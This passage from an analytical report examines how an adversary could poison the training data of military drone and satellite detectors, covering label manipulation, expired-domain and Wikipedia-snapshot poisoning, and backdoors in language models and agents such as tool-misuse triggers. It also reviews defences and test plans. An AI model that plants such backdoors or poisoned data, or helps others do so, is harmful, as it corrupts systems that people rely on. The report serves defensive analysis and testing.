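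The figure of 250 is specific to that task. *SilentCall* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent misuse software tools, in 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. When there were too many planted examples relative to ordinary ones, the model also misbehaved without the trigger, which exposed the backdoor.

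Nobody appears to have tested whether a fixed number of planted pictures is enough to backdoor an image detector, however large its training set. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) provides the best evidence that it might be, from a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Three hundred planted pictures worked equally well among 50,000 clean ones and among 3 million. With 75, the effect weakened once the set passed a million. Larger models were easier to backdoor.

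Other evidence is less clear on whether the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share of the training set. The detector studies in the table each used one size of training set, so they can't separate the two effects. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) kept the share at 1 percent while changing the size of the set, and found no consistent trend in how well several attacks on image classifiers worked. If only the number mattered, the larger sets should have been easier to poison. The formula of Seddik and Seddik also implies that the same number of poisoned pictures needs a trigger about three times as strong in a set a hundred times larger.

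A roughly constant number of planted pictures, in the hundreds or low thousands, could plausibly be enough to poison a detector, but only if the attacker controls the labels. In a set of 5 million frames, that might mean 300 pictures, whereas a share of 0.9 percent would mean 45,000. For Red, however, the labels matter more than either figure. Souly's team decided the full content of every planted document, and Carlini and Terzis chose the caption for every planted picture.

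### From drone footage to a deployed detector

The firm Enabled Intelligence is to use half a million hours of drone video from a training dataset open to NATO and Ukrainian users, according to *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026). *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine's own platform, Avengers AI Labs, collects data from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, including images of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. In Russia, more than 40 organisations have joined the defence ministry's data service, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026).

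Only a small part of such footage becomes training data. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British companies can train models on the Avengers collection. A single camera records five million frames in 46 hours. The half million hours belong to a different project, but the comparison gives an idea of how little footage is selected for training.

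| Step | What Blue does | What Red controls |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | Decides where its drones fly | How its vehicles look, where and when they appear, what it stages |
| Selection | Keeps a small share of frames and drops near-duplicates | How unusual or how common a scene is |
| Labelling | Draws and names the boxes | What an annotator can make out in the frame |
| Training | Chooses the network, the mix of data and the number of passes | Nothing |
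| Checking | Tests the new version on held-back images | Nothing directly, though its staged scenes may be among those images |
| Deployment | Loads the new version and later replaces it | When and where to show a trigger |

The way engineers select training data can work in Red's favour. They often look for frames that confuse the current model, since a thousandth picture of an ordinary truck adds little. A truck with a strange marking is therefore more likely to get into the training set than a plain one, but it is also more likely to make someone ask why the marking is there.

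Without any access, Red could do the most harm during **labelling**. If an annotator overlooks a truck under a good net, the truck gets no box and the detector learns to treat it as background. Ma and colleagues deliberately left out the box for the wearer of the T-shirt. The risk grows if Blue saves time by letting its current detector draw the first boxes for people to correct, because a disguise that beats that detector would arrive without a box and a hurried annotator might not add one. Blue can limit this by labelling from the whole flight instead of single frames. A truck that is invisible at 400 metres may be obvious at 50, or in the thermal video, and the annotator can then add the box to the earlier frames.

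Testing only for accuracy can miss a backdoor. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that backdoors in classifiers of digits and clothing worked at least 96.7 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 points. If Blue draws its test images from the same footage as its training images, the test may even score the error as correct, because the same overlooked trucks will be labeled as background there too.

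*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a specialised check that looks for abnormal patterns in the raw boxes a detector produces before software removes the overlapping ones. The paper tests it on three types of backdoor, which make an object disappear, change its class or insert one that isn't there. It includes only backdoored models with an mAP above 60 on clean pictures and below 5 on pictures with the trigger. The most Red could hope for is a backdoor that works some of the time, which would not have met these criteria, so the tests don't show whether the method would catch one.

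The British companies train inside the protected Ukrainian platform, and the data doesn't leave it. This makes it harder for an outsider to tamper with the data, but if a staged scene is already in the shared frames, every company that uses them trains on it.

### Withheld appearances, mislabelled decoys and planted triggers

Red can do three different things with its control of the scene, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

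Red can withhold an appearance by keeping a vehicle, paint scheme or cover out of sight until it needs it. Blue's training set then contains no pictures of it, as with the first zebra trucks. Armies have long done something similar with radars, keeping some modes off in peacetime so that nobody can record them. Withholding an appearance isn't strictly poisoning, because Red plants nothing, and it doesn't require Blue to make a mistake.

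The advantage is temporary. If a detector needs 2,000 pictures of the new look and Blue collects 100 usable ones a day, Red has about 20 days plus the time Blue takes to train and distribute the new version. Blue can shorten this by rendering artificial pictures as soon as it has a few real ones. Withholding also hampers Red, because its crews can't train with the equipment in the open and its detectors won't recognise it unless Red has trained them in secret.

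If Blue's annotators label a decoy as real equipment, the next detector learns the decoy's features as those of real equipment. This mostly preserves an existing weakness, since a good decoy scores highly before any retraining. It does more harm if the decoy differs consistently from the real vehicle in a way the detector could otherwise have learned to reject. Red needs only a decoy that can fool a person looking at a still frame. Blue can correct the labels later, for instance after a strike shows burning rubber, if it has recorded which frames show which object.

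A planted trigger would be the most valuable to Red because it could stay hidden until the day of an attack, but it is also by far the hardest to achieve.

### A hundred staged pictures among 2,000

Suppose Blue has 2,000 labelled truck images, and 100 of them (5 percent) show trucks that Red staged with a large yellow diamond on the side and roof. Red hopes that Blue's next detector will ignore any truck with a diamond. In the detector experiments above, poisoning about 1 to 5 percent of the training set was enough, but the attackers in those experiments controlled the labels.

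Blue's annotators label the trucks as trucks. Every diamond in the training set then belongs to a labeled truck, so the best score for a truck with a diamond is 1. If anything, Red has made its trucks easier to find. If the annotators overlook ten of the 100 trucks, the best score is still 0.9. The score falls below the threshold of 0.5 only if they overlook more than half, and trucks that hard to see don't need a backdoor.

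Red would likely gain little by instead putting diamonds on earth mounds and other objects that Blue will correctly leave without a box. The detector probably gives a mound a very low score already, say 0.02, so the loss on that picture is −log(0.98), or 0.02. A truck that scores 0.9 but is wrongly labeled "background" has a loss of −log(0.1), or 2.3, more than a hundred times as much. Training changes the weights mainly where the loss is large, so the network would learn almost nothing about diamonds from the mounds. Clean-label attackers alter pixels for the same reason. Dao and colleagues explain that Turner and colleagues pioneered the method by obscuring the pictures' natural features, so that the model had to rely on the trigger.

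The 100 truck pictures might help Red cause false alarms by making the detector report cheap objects with diamonds as trucks. As in the sunglasses experiment, the labels are correct and the pictures make up 5 percent of the class. Based on that experiment, Red should expect no effect in most cases and occasionally a moderate one. The comparison is loose, since faces at close range are very different from trucks seen from the air.

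Even with a marking that could work, much else has to go right:

- Blue's drones have to film the staged trucks for long enough. If Blue keeps one frame in 10,000 at random, Red needs about nine hours of footage to get 100 frames into the set. Because Blue drops near-duplicates, those hours have to cover many places and days.
- The annotators have to label the pictures in the way Red needs.
- The marking has to survive the distance. Carlini and Terzis found that a patch of 2 by 2 pixels was too small and that the attack began to work at 4 by 4. At 400 metres, with the camera described at the start of the report, four pixels cover about one metre, or nearly three if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels.
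- The network has to learn the association instead of relying on the truck's shape.
- Blue's checks have to miss it.
- The poisoned version has to be in use when Red shows the diamond.

If these six conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being met, the plan would succeed 26 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, it would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. Red couldn't know the odds in advance, and testing the trigger on a live drone would show it to Blue's cameras. If a single analyst noticed the diamonds, Blue could search the data for them, correct or delete the pictures, and treat the marking as a warning sign from then on.

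Red's chances are much better if one of the annotators works for it. An annotator who removes the bounding boxes from 100 diamond trucks creates the same kind of poison that Ma and colleagues used, so Red's problem becomes getting insider access.

### No confirmed battlefield case

No publicly confirmed case of an army poisoning an opponent's battlefield recognition system appears to exist as of early December 2026. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four main cases, none involving a military detector: a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016, the manipulation of Wikipedia and an image collection, a pro-Russian network of websites, and a research study on drug doses. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a US Marine Corps thesis, made an early military comparison of evasion and poisoning using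 simulated data.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An army that found poisoned data would have good reason to keep quiet, and one that had not found it would notice only that its detector sometimes misses trucks. *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, a Breaking Defense opinion article about language models, says it is unclear whether the US Department of Defense has already met the problem in its own systems. It argues that only full retraining can remove planted material, and that developers seldom do this because of the cost. Battlefield detectors are smaller and their owners retrain them often, so planted pictures have less time to do harm, but only if Blue also removes them from the stored data.

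The zebra trucks come closest to a real case. Ukrainian forces have said they are adapting to the paint, so pictures of striped trucks have very probably entered their training data. But no account suggests that the Russian crews painted the trucks to influence that data.

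## Poisoning through open, crowdsourced and commercial imagery

Blue can train on images that other people collected, and Red can sometimes add to or alter the sources of those images, even though it can't change the pixels or labels of footage on Blue's servers. When Red publishes an image itself, it controls every pixel and often the caption.

How much this helps depends on the source. The last column of the table is an estimate because armies rarely disclose what data they train their models on.

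| Source | Who can add or alter pictures | Checks | Who writes the label | Chance that Red's material shapes a fielded detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished research collections | The publisher, or someone offering an altered copy | Review before release | The publisher's annotators | Very low |
| Web image collections | Whoever controls the website hosting a picture | File checks in some collections | The website, through its caption | Low for a drone, higher for large models at headquarters |
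| Uploaded datasets and models | Anyone with an account | Few | The uploader | Low, unless Blue downloads carelessly |
| Social media and Telegram | Anyone | Blue's own analysts | Blue's annotators, with the post as a hint | Low to moderate |
| Citizen reporting apps | Registered users | Identity checks, comparison with other reports | The reporter, then Blue | Low |
| Commercial satellites | Red, by staging the scene | Comparison with other pictures | Analysts at Blue or at the provider | Low to moderate |

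### Finished research collections

xView, the satellite collection on which RAND's team trained one of its detectors, has an official origin. Hartnett and colleagues explain that a US Defense Department innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency assembled it for national security and disaster response. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, describe how they made it. They took the coordinates of mines, ports and airfields from open databases, looked at satellite pictures to confirm that the right objects were there, and cut out squares of one kilometre a side. At 30 centimetres per pixel, an eight-metre truck is about 27 pixels long.

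Trained annotators at a single facility drew the boxes. Each handled one general category and chose a precise class such as "cargo truck" only when sure. Colleagues and supervisors reviewed the work. Experts then labelled six sample squares from each batch and compared their labels with the annotators'. To pass, a batch had to include at least 95 percent of the objects the experts found, and at least 75 percent of its boxes had to be right. If the sample held 100 real objects, a batch could therefore pass with 95 of them found and 31 wrong boxes.

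These checks were meant to catch careless mistakes, but they missed many. *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery* (2018) reports that annotators had mislabelled or missed many objects. One class of truck had only 149 examples, so by adding 100 pictures Red would have supplied 40 percent of the enlarged class.

Red had almost no way to get a staged scene into xView. It would have had to stage the scene before the satellite passed, and the team would then have had to choose that square. The collection covers about 1,400 square kilometres, roughly 1/100,000 of the Earth's land. The team was more likely to choose an airfield than a field, because it was looking for airfields. Hartnett and colleagues also expected a model trained on xView to do poorly at closer ranges, so such a model is a weak starting point for a low-flying drone.

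MSTAR, the American radar collection from the 1990s, is also closed to new contributors. The realistic risk with both collections is an altered copy, since people often download old collections from someone other than the publisher. Blue can guard against this by comparing each file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the publisher's hash. Any change to the file changes the hash.

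### Buying the address of a picture

Publishers of the largest web image collections usually distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the pictures themselves, to avoid storage costs and trouble over privacy and copyright. Each user then downloads the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how to exploit this. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture at the old address, while the list keeps the original caption. They named the method split-view poisoning because the publisher and the later user see different pictures.

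At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, for $60 a year. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of it for $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year compiling the list and some domains had expired in that time.

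The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these collections. They bought six expired domains for each of ten collections, logged the requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions, so he has to look for domains whose captions suit his purpose. To test whether changing only the pictures is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 percent of it, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60 percent of the time.

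This would help Red less than it seems to. The attack changed the model's answer for one particular image, whereas a truck looks different in every frame. A drone's detector is also unlikely to have been trained on such a collection. Public YOLO models usually start from COCO, whose publishers distribute the image files rather than links to them, so there are no expired domains to buy. Red would have a better chance against the large models that match images with text, which are trained on web collections and which Blue might use at headquarters to search its video archive.

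Publishers have partly fixed this weakness. Carlini and colleagues warned them, and six collections, including LAION-400M, now provide a hash for each picture, which the most popular download program can check. But three large collections that appeared after the paper's first release were published without hashes. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. They searched two collections for domains that had changed both owner and content, and the only one that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Their search of LAION-400M ended in August 2022.

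### Timing an edit before a snapshot

Red can also change a source that it controls for only a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, where editors often reverse vandalism quickly. Developers train on complete copies rather than the live site, and in 2022 Wikipedia made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying program went through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before then stays in the copy even if an editor removes it an hour later.

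The edit fails if the copying program has already passed the article, or if someone reverses the edit before the program reaches it. Allowing for both, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the copies of 6.5 percent of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest figure was 25.3 percent. They calculated these rates from edit records and changed nothing on the site. They said that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these rates.

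The proposed remedies would force an attacker to keep control for longer. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90 percent, of them. Holding each copy back for a day and applying later corrections would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but *AI Data Security* (May 2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and allied agencies, still described the copies as happening at known times.

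Red could use Wikipedia to poison image data as well as text, because some web collections list many images from its articles. For example, Red could replace a photograph of its own vehicle with one of a different model. The same method would work on any page that Blue copies on a schedule Red can guess.

### Uploading a dataset or a model

If Red publishes a whole dataset, it has nearly everything the published attacks assume. *CBV* (2026) describes this scenario for models that combine pictures and text. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model puts a poisoned dataset on a public site and waits for someone to train on it. The last step is the hard one, because an army would have to choose Red's dataset from among thousands.

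Red could instead upload a poisoned model. Hershkovitz's memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), dated April 2026 and published in July, describes attackers who publish a doctored model under a name almost identical to that of a trusted one. His example is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration with a language model. Vision models can be doctored too. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) planted backdoors in several kinds of segmentation model, including SAM, a widely reused general-purpose model, and six representative defences gave only limited protection. These attacks rely on changed labels, which someone uploading his own model can write himself.

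Attackers could also poison a model through hired annotators. Hershkovitz cites a study of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that judged 25 to 35 percent of responses suspicious or unreliable. He infers that 3 to 5 percent of annotators working together could distort a model. This is plausible because coordinated errors all push a model in the same direction, unlike careless ones, but he cites no test on a detector.

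Voting would weaken such a group considerably. Suppose three annotators label each picture, the majority decides, and 5 percent of all annotators work for Red. The chance that at least two of the three do is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007

or 0.7 percent, against 5 percent with a single annotator. The protection disappears if Red's annotators can choose which pictures to label, as Hershkovitz says some platforms allow.

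### Telegram footage and reporting apps

Both armies' units and supporters post large amounts of video on Telegram, a messaging service with public channels. Blue has good reason to want this footage because it shows Red's equipment close up, in Red's depots and on its roads, where Blue's drones seldom fly. Anyone can open a channel, so Red can post footage under a Ukrainian or neutral name.

Blue's annotators still draw the bounding boxes, but they rely on the information in the post. A blurred shape captioned "destroyed T-90" will probably enter the training set as a T-90. Red can therefore influence these labels in a way it can't with footage from Blue's own drones. Red could also alter the pixels before posting, but Telegram usually compresses photographs and videos, and Blue may then shrink the frames. Both steps blur the fine patterns that clean-label attacks depend on, but neither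 would change a false caption.

Ukraine also collects photographs and locations of Russian troops from the public through the government's eVorog chatbot, which requires people to identify themselves in the state's digital identity app. The identity check keeps out casual fakes, but not false reports from people acting under pressure in occupied territory. The reports are meant to help find targets, and there appears to be no public account of anyone training a detector on them. A false report is therefore more likely to waste a reconnaissance flight than to poison a model.

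Pictures on social media may also be entirely artificial. Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, says in ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* that AI-generated or altered "satellite" images circulated during recent events involving Iran, and he expects them to become easier to make. Frank Backes, who heads a US body for sharing information on threats to space systems, says in the same article that such fakes are not yet common. If Blue gathers pictures of airfields automatically from the web, it can collect these fakes and their captions.

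### Staging a scene for a satellite

Red can't change the pixels in a commercial satellite picture without breaking into the provider's systems, but it can change what is on the ground. Commercial satellite orbits are public, and most camera satellites pass over a place at about the same local time of day, so Red can cover its aircraft or put out dummies shortly before a pass. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, engineers similarly worked mainly at night and put their equipment back in its usual place by morning so that American analysts would see nothing new.

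An annotator labelling pictures for a detector would be fooled in the same way as those human analysts. If Red leaves dummy launchers in the open for several passes and the annotator labels them as launchers, the mislabelled images affect the next detector just as mislabelled decoys in Blue's own drone footage would.

A second provider makes staging harder. Suppose Red shows its dummies for two hours around a known pass, on a day with ten hours of daylight. A picture that another company takes at a random time in daylight has a 20 percent chance of also showing them. The chance that three such pictures all do is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. But real launchers move too, so a launcher's absence from the next picture is only weak evidence that it was a dummy. Comparing pictures works better for things that should stay put, such as buildings and aircraft under repair.

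*The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026), a May article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines threats to AI that interprets satellite images. It cites experiments from 2022 and 2023 on backdoors in satellite image models, and the interference that obscured Sevastopol in radar images. He's 2025 conference abstract, *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, lists four threats to such software: poisoning its data, evading it, inferring facts about its training data, and copying the model.

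Red could do the last two only if it could query the model, which may be possible with a commercial service that sells automated analysis of satellite images. Red could become a customer through a front company, order analyses of its own bases and see which of its vehicles the software finds. It could then take its time testing its camouflage on the service. If Blue buys its analysis from the same company, Red could in effect query Blue's model.

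He's proposed defence in the abstract has six parts:

- control over access to data and models, and over their quality
- more robust models
- better monitoring of the satellite systems
- better-informed staff
- risk management that adapts
- plans for when something goes wrong

These are sensible but general, and the abstract gives no measurements of how well any of them works.

### How far the material travels

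Hershkovitz's main argument in the INSS memorandum is that a single poisoned source can reach many users. Defence and intelligence agencies adapt public models, so an adversary who corrupts a widely used dataset or model could influence a classified system without breaking into it. He adds that suspicion of poisoning alone can make commanders distrust their tools.

The best evidence that hostile material reaches training data concerns text. In July 2026 Mark Ginsberg reported in Breaking Defense on an audit by Atlantic Council researchers of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The researchers found articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and a Chinese influence operation, and a major open model reproduced some of this content almost word for word. No one needed a login to get the articles into the archive. The audit doesn't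 show that the publishers were targeting AI models rather than readers, and there seems to be no comparable finding for pictures of military equipment.

The memorandum gives only hypothetical military examples, such as a painted symbol that makes satellite software report any ship carrying it as friendly. It also lists the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION among prominent real-world examples, although Carlini and colleagues did not alter either.

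The steps between a poisoned web image and Blue's deployed model also protect Blue. The poison's effect has to persist through the training of a general model, then further training on Blue's own footage, and then a change of camera and viewing angle. Blue loses much of this protection if it downloads a finished vehicle detector and uses it almost unchanged.

### What the defences catch

Provenance records show where a picture came from and who has changed it. The NSA guidance recommends storing training data in a digitally signed database that nobody can edit undetected, checking the signature before every training run, and stopping the run if the check fails. It also recommends content credentials, which attach signed information about a picture's origin and edits to the picture itself. The agency warns that credentials can't show whether the content is true; a genuine photograph of a dummy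 tank, for example, would pass every check.

Strict hash checks also reject many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues tested them on a 2018 collection of 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. A strict check would therefore discard 62 percent of the surviving pictures. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

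**Comparison between sources** catches files that someone has altered in one place. For web data, the NSA suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. But Hershkovitz points out that other sites copy Wikipedia, so many sites can soon seem to confirm a single false entry.

Hershkovitz says there is no easy way to check what a satellite classifier reports, so a poisoned one could mislead analysts for months. Industry executives told ISS Tracker that the wealth of imagery makes false claims easier than ever to debunk. These claims concern different faults. A second provider's picture exposes a forged image, but if the same poisoned classifier classifies both pictures, it will make the same mistake twice, so a person or a different model has to check them. Ginsberg also reports that several companies have limited what they publish under pressure from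 the US government, which leaves fewer pictures for comparison.

Software that looks for signs of tampering in a single image would help when there is nothing to compare the image with. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) studies this approach for patches, small pixel changes and AI-generated alterations.

**Trusted data** is a small set of pictures that Blue knows are clean, which software uses as a reference for checking the rest. It has to be very clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which one poisoned picture among 100 trusted ones made a detection method worse than guessing. Checking by eye doesn't guarantee that the set is clean. In the same study, 48 professional annotators missed over 86 percent of the poisoned pictures that had altered pixels and correct labels. Blue can avoid the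 problem by making its own trusted set, for instance by filming captured vehicles on its own training ground, where Red can't alter the scene or the files.

**Outlier removal** deletes training pictures that look unusual to the software. Han and colleagues compared several methods on a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, 500 of them poisoned. The table covers one of the attacks, which tries to make a model misclassify a single chosen picture.

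| Method | Pictures removed | Poisoned pictures among them | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Deep k-NN: removes pictures whose label differs from that of similar ones | 225 | 39 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift: removes the 1,000 that seem least clean | 1,000 | 51 | 40% |
| EPIC: removes pictures isolated from the rest | 20,174 | 60 | 5% |
| SAGE: compares each picture with 22 verified ones | 897 | 480 | 5% |

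SAGE, the researchers' own method, found almost all the poison and threw away little else. EPIC stopped the attack just as often but discarded 40 percent of the data, most of it harmless. In a war, unusual pictures may be the ones Blue needs most, such as the first photographs of a striped truck.

The last column probably makes all four methods look better than they are. The model trained without a defence classified 95 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, and the one trained after Deep k-NN only 90 percent. Removing 225 of 50,000 pictures can't plausibly have lowered accuracy by five points, so the researchers may have trained the two models differently, and that alone could have disrupted a delicate attack. The number of poisoned pictures found is the more reliable measure.

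SAGE did less well against backdoors. It cut the success rate of four attacks from about 90 percent or more to between 13 and 46 percent. Another method, FLARE, cut it to about 10 percent or less, but the resulting models got only about half of ordinary pictures right. SAGE also requires someone to find and confirm two poisoned pictures first. All these tests used computed pixel changes, which leave a trace in the file that software can look for, while a staged scene leaves no such trace.

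The NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, but this probably helps less than one would expect, given the 250-document result for language models.

### Poisoning before a war begins

An army has the best chance of getting its material into an opponent's training data years before the fighting, when nobody is checking for it. Lawyers disagree about whether states may do this.

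Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to use data poisoning in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025). He would treat it as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. He expects poisoning to cost little and its detection to cost the other side a great deal. His preferred method is to have an engineer work secretly for the United States inside a foreign laboratory, which he considers the riskiest option but the most likely to succeed. His proposal therefore doesn't rely mainly on what an outsider can reach.

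He also recommends small distortions that build up slowly. These would get around the rule of thumb in the NSA guidance that gradual changes in a model's performance come from natural drift, while abrupt ones are a likely sign of attack.

Conti accepts that the law of armed conflict doesn't bind such operations in peacetime, but wants planners to follow its principles anyway by poisoning only military systems and designing triggers that work only in clearly military situations. He concedes that corrupted data would make errors more likely but not certain. He also admits that an adversary might keep using the damaged system, kill civilians with it and blame the United States. He considers the United States particularly vulnerable to poisoning because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data.

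In a January 2026 essay for Articles of War, Samuel White finds the international law on poisoning fairly clear once a war has begun, as it has between Russia and Ukraine. The ordinary laws of war apply to the use of a poisoned system, and the poisoning may itself count as an attack if the poisoner can reasonably expect it to cause injury or damage. Those laws don't apply to poisoning done before a war, even if it causes harm later. Human rights law might limit some cases, but it applies only weakly across borders.

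White rejects the comparison with ordinary sabotage. Bad petrol in an armoured vehicle damages that vehicle, usually soon, whereas civilians and armies share datasets, and removing poisoned data from a trained model may be impossible. He suggests applying the Martens Clause, a passage in the law of war since 1899 that protects people under humanitarian principles where no treaty covers a case. This would mean asking whether the poisoner could foresee harm to civilians, whether civilians depend on the data, and whether anyone could undo the damage. White acknowledges that most lawyers think the clause applies only in armed conflict, and that it would supply neither detailed rules nor a way to prove who poisoned the data.

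Conti and White are partly answering different questions, since a president's finding can make an operation lawful under American law without settling its status under international law. But White's questions also reveal a problem with Conti's plan. Poisoning one weapons laboratory's private data could stay within his limits, but poisoning a public collection could not, because the poisoner cannot control who downloads it and most of those who do are probably civilians.

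## Turning access assumptions into test conditions

Testers can't try every route open to Red, from applying white paint to poisoning data collected from the web. They have to choose which Red they are testing against and write the choice down, because a result against an enemy who holds the model's weights is a poor guide to how the model will perform against one who can only use paint.

### Writing an assumption that someone can check

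The usual labels for attacker access are too vague to serve as test conditions. Zhang and colleagues at RAND use "black-box" for an attacker who has no access to Blue's model and must build a stand-in. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, uses it for an attacker who can send the model inputs and read its outputs, and calls an attacker who can't "blind". A test that specifies only "black-box" access could therefore give the red team (the people who play Red in a test) ten thousand queries or none.

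A usable assumption answers five questions, and a referee can check each answer. The table does this for a painted truck.

| Question | Assumption | What the referee does |
|---|---|---|
| What can Red change? | The paint on its own truck, but not the truck's shape | Photographs the truck before each flight |
| What does Red know? | The drone's camera and the detector's family, but not its weights or training images | Keeps the model on a computer the red team can't reach, and asks members whether they ever worked on it |
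| How long does Red have? | 14 days, for one design | Records when the team hands in the design |
| What feedback does Red get? | Whether a drone attacked the truck | Passes on that fact and nothing else |
| Who else sees the change? | The drone's operator, on live video | Asks the operator whether anything looked odd before revealing the purpose of the test |

RAND's knowledge experiment varied only the second of these answers. Time and feedback can matter as much, since a team that sees the detector's scores after every flight can improve its paint before the next one.

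### A test plan for a truck-finding drone

Suppose Blue wants to test a drone that searches a road from 400 metres, marks trucks on the video and leaves the decision to an operator. The test plan covers five things Red might do.

| Red's measure | What the red team gets | Control | What testers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude paint | White paint, one afternoon, no technical information | The same truck in plain green | Passes with an alert; passes in which an operator spots the truck without the software |
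| Optimised texture | A public detector, the camera's specifications, 14 days, one design | The same truck in film printed with a random pattern in the same colours | The same, for both films |
| Decoys | Ten inflatable trucks, the drones' usual routes, a view of which dummies Blue attacks | Ten ordinary objects of similar size in the same places | Real trucks found; munitions the operators would have spent on dummies |
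| Navigation spoofing | A transmitter on a licensed range, the public signal format | The same flight with no interference, and with jamming alone | Position error; time until the drone or operator notices; trucks found on the assigned road |
| Staged training footage | Marked trucks that Blue's drones film for two weeks; no access to files or labels | A model trained on the same footage, with unmarked trucks instead | Marked trucks that each model finds; staged frames that reach the training set |

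**Paint and texture.** Testers should count passes, not frames, because the frames of one pass aren't independent. If the crude paint cuts the share of passes with an alert from 90 to 70 percent, the sample-size formula used earlier gives

7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.7)² = 58.8

or 59 passes with each truck. At six passes an hour, that is about 20 hours of flying, compared with the seven weeks Red needed in the earlier example. The plain and painted trucks can drive in the same column, so that they share the light, the weather and the operator, and the crews should swap the paint schemes between the trucks halfway in case one truck is easier to find.

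The texture takes more flying to test because a fair trial compares it with the random film. If the random film lowers the share to 80 percent and the optimised one lowers it to 70, telling them apart takes 291 passes of each, or about 97 hours of flying.

To test the crude paint, several crews should each invent a scheme without seeing the detector's output. A single scheme might fool the detector by luck, and Blue needs to know how well such hasty paint usually works.

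The control for the decoy test uses ordinary objects because any ten extra objects beside a road give the operators more to look at. Comparing the dummies with this control should show how much more harm comes from their looking like trucks. The operators shouldn't know how many dummies there are, or whether there are any.

**Spoofing.** An accuracy test on recorded images would miss the effect of spoofing. If a counterfeit navigation signal shifts the drone 300 metres sideways while its camera covers a strip 460 metres wide, only 160 metres of the assigned strip, or 35 percent, remain in view. A detector that finds 90 percent of the trucks in view then finds about 31 percent of the trucks it was sent to look for, although its score on the recorded images hasn't changed. A flight with jamming alone shows whether the drone performs better when it detects that it has lost its position.

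Blue's regular annotators and engineers should process the staged footage without knowing about the test. They should work on a copy of the training store so that no staged footage ends up in a fielded model. The testers then follow the staged frames through each step. If the drones record 10,000 of them, the engineers select 60 and the annotators mislabel three, Blue has learned which steps protect it, even if the final model behaves normally.

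Training is partly random, so the same footage can produce different detectors. Testers should train perhaps five models with the staged frames and five without. If the five clean models find between 84 and 91 percent of marked trucks, a poisoned model that finds 86 percent would not show that the poisoning worked. A separate run in which an insider changes the labels would show how much Red would gain by recruiting an annotator.

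### What a full-knowledge digital test is good for

A test can skip the flights by giving the red team the model's weights and letting it alter the images directly. Zhang and colleagues call this the best case for Red. It is cheap and gives a useful upper bound on the attack's effect. If a pattern computed with the real weights and pasted perfectly into the image hardly lowers the score, a printed pattern computed on a substitute model is unlikely to do better.

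On-screen results are a poor forecast of field performance. RAND's patches, for example, worked on screen but failed in the desert. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) makes the same criticism of most published demonstrations, in which researchers control the data completely and can see inside the model.

Running several versions of the attack shows where it weakens. The numbers here are invented and give the percentage points by which each version lowers a detection rate of 90 percent.

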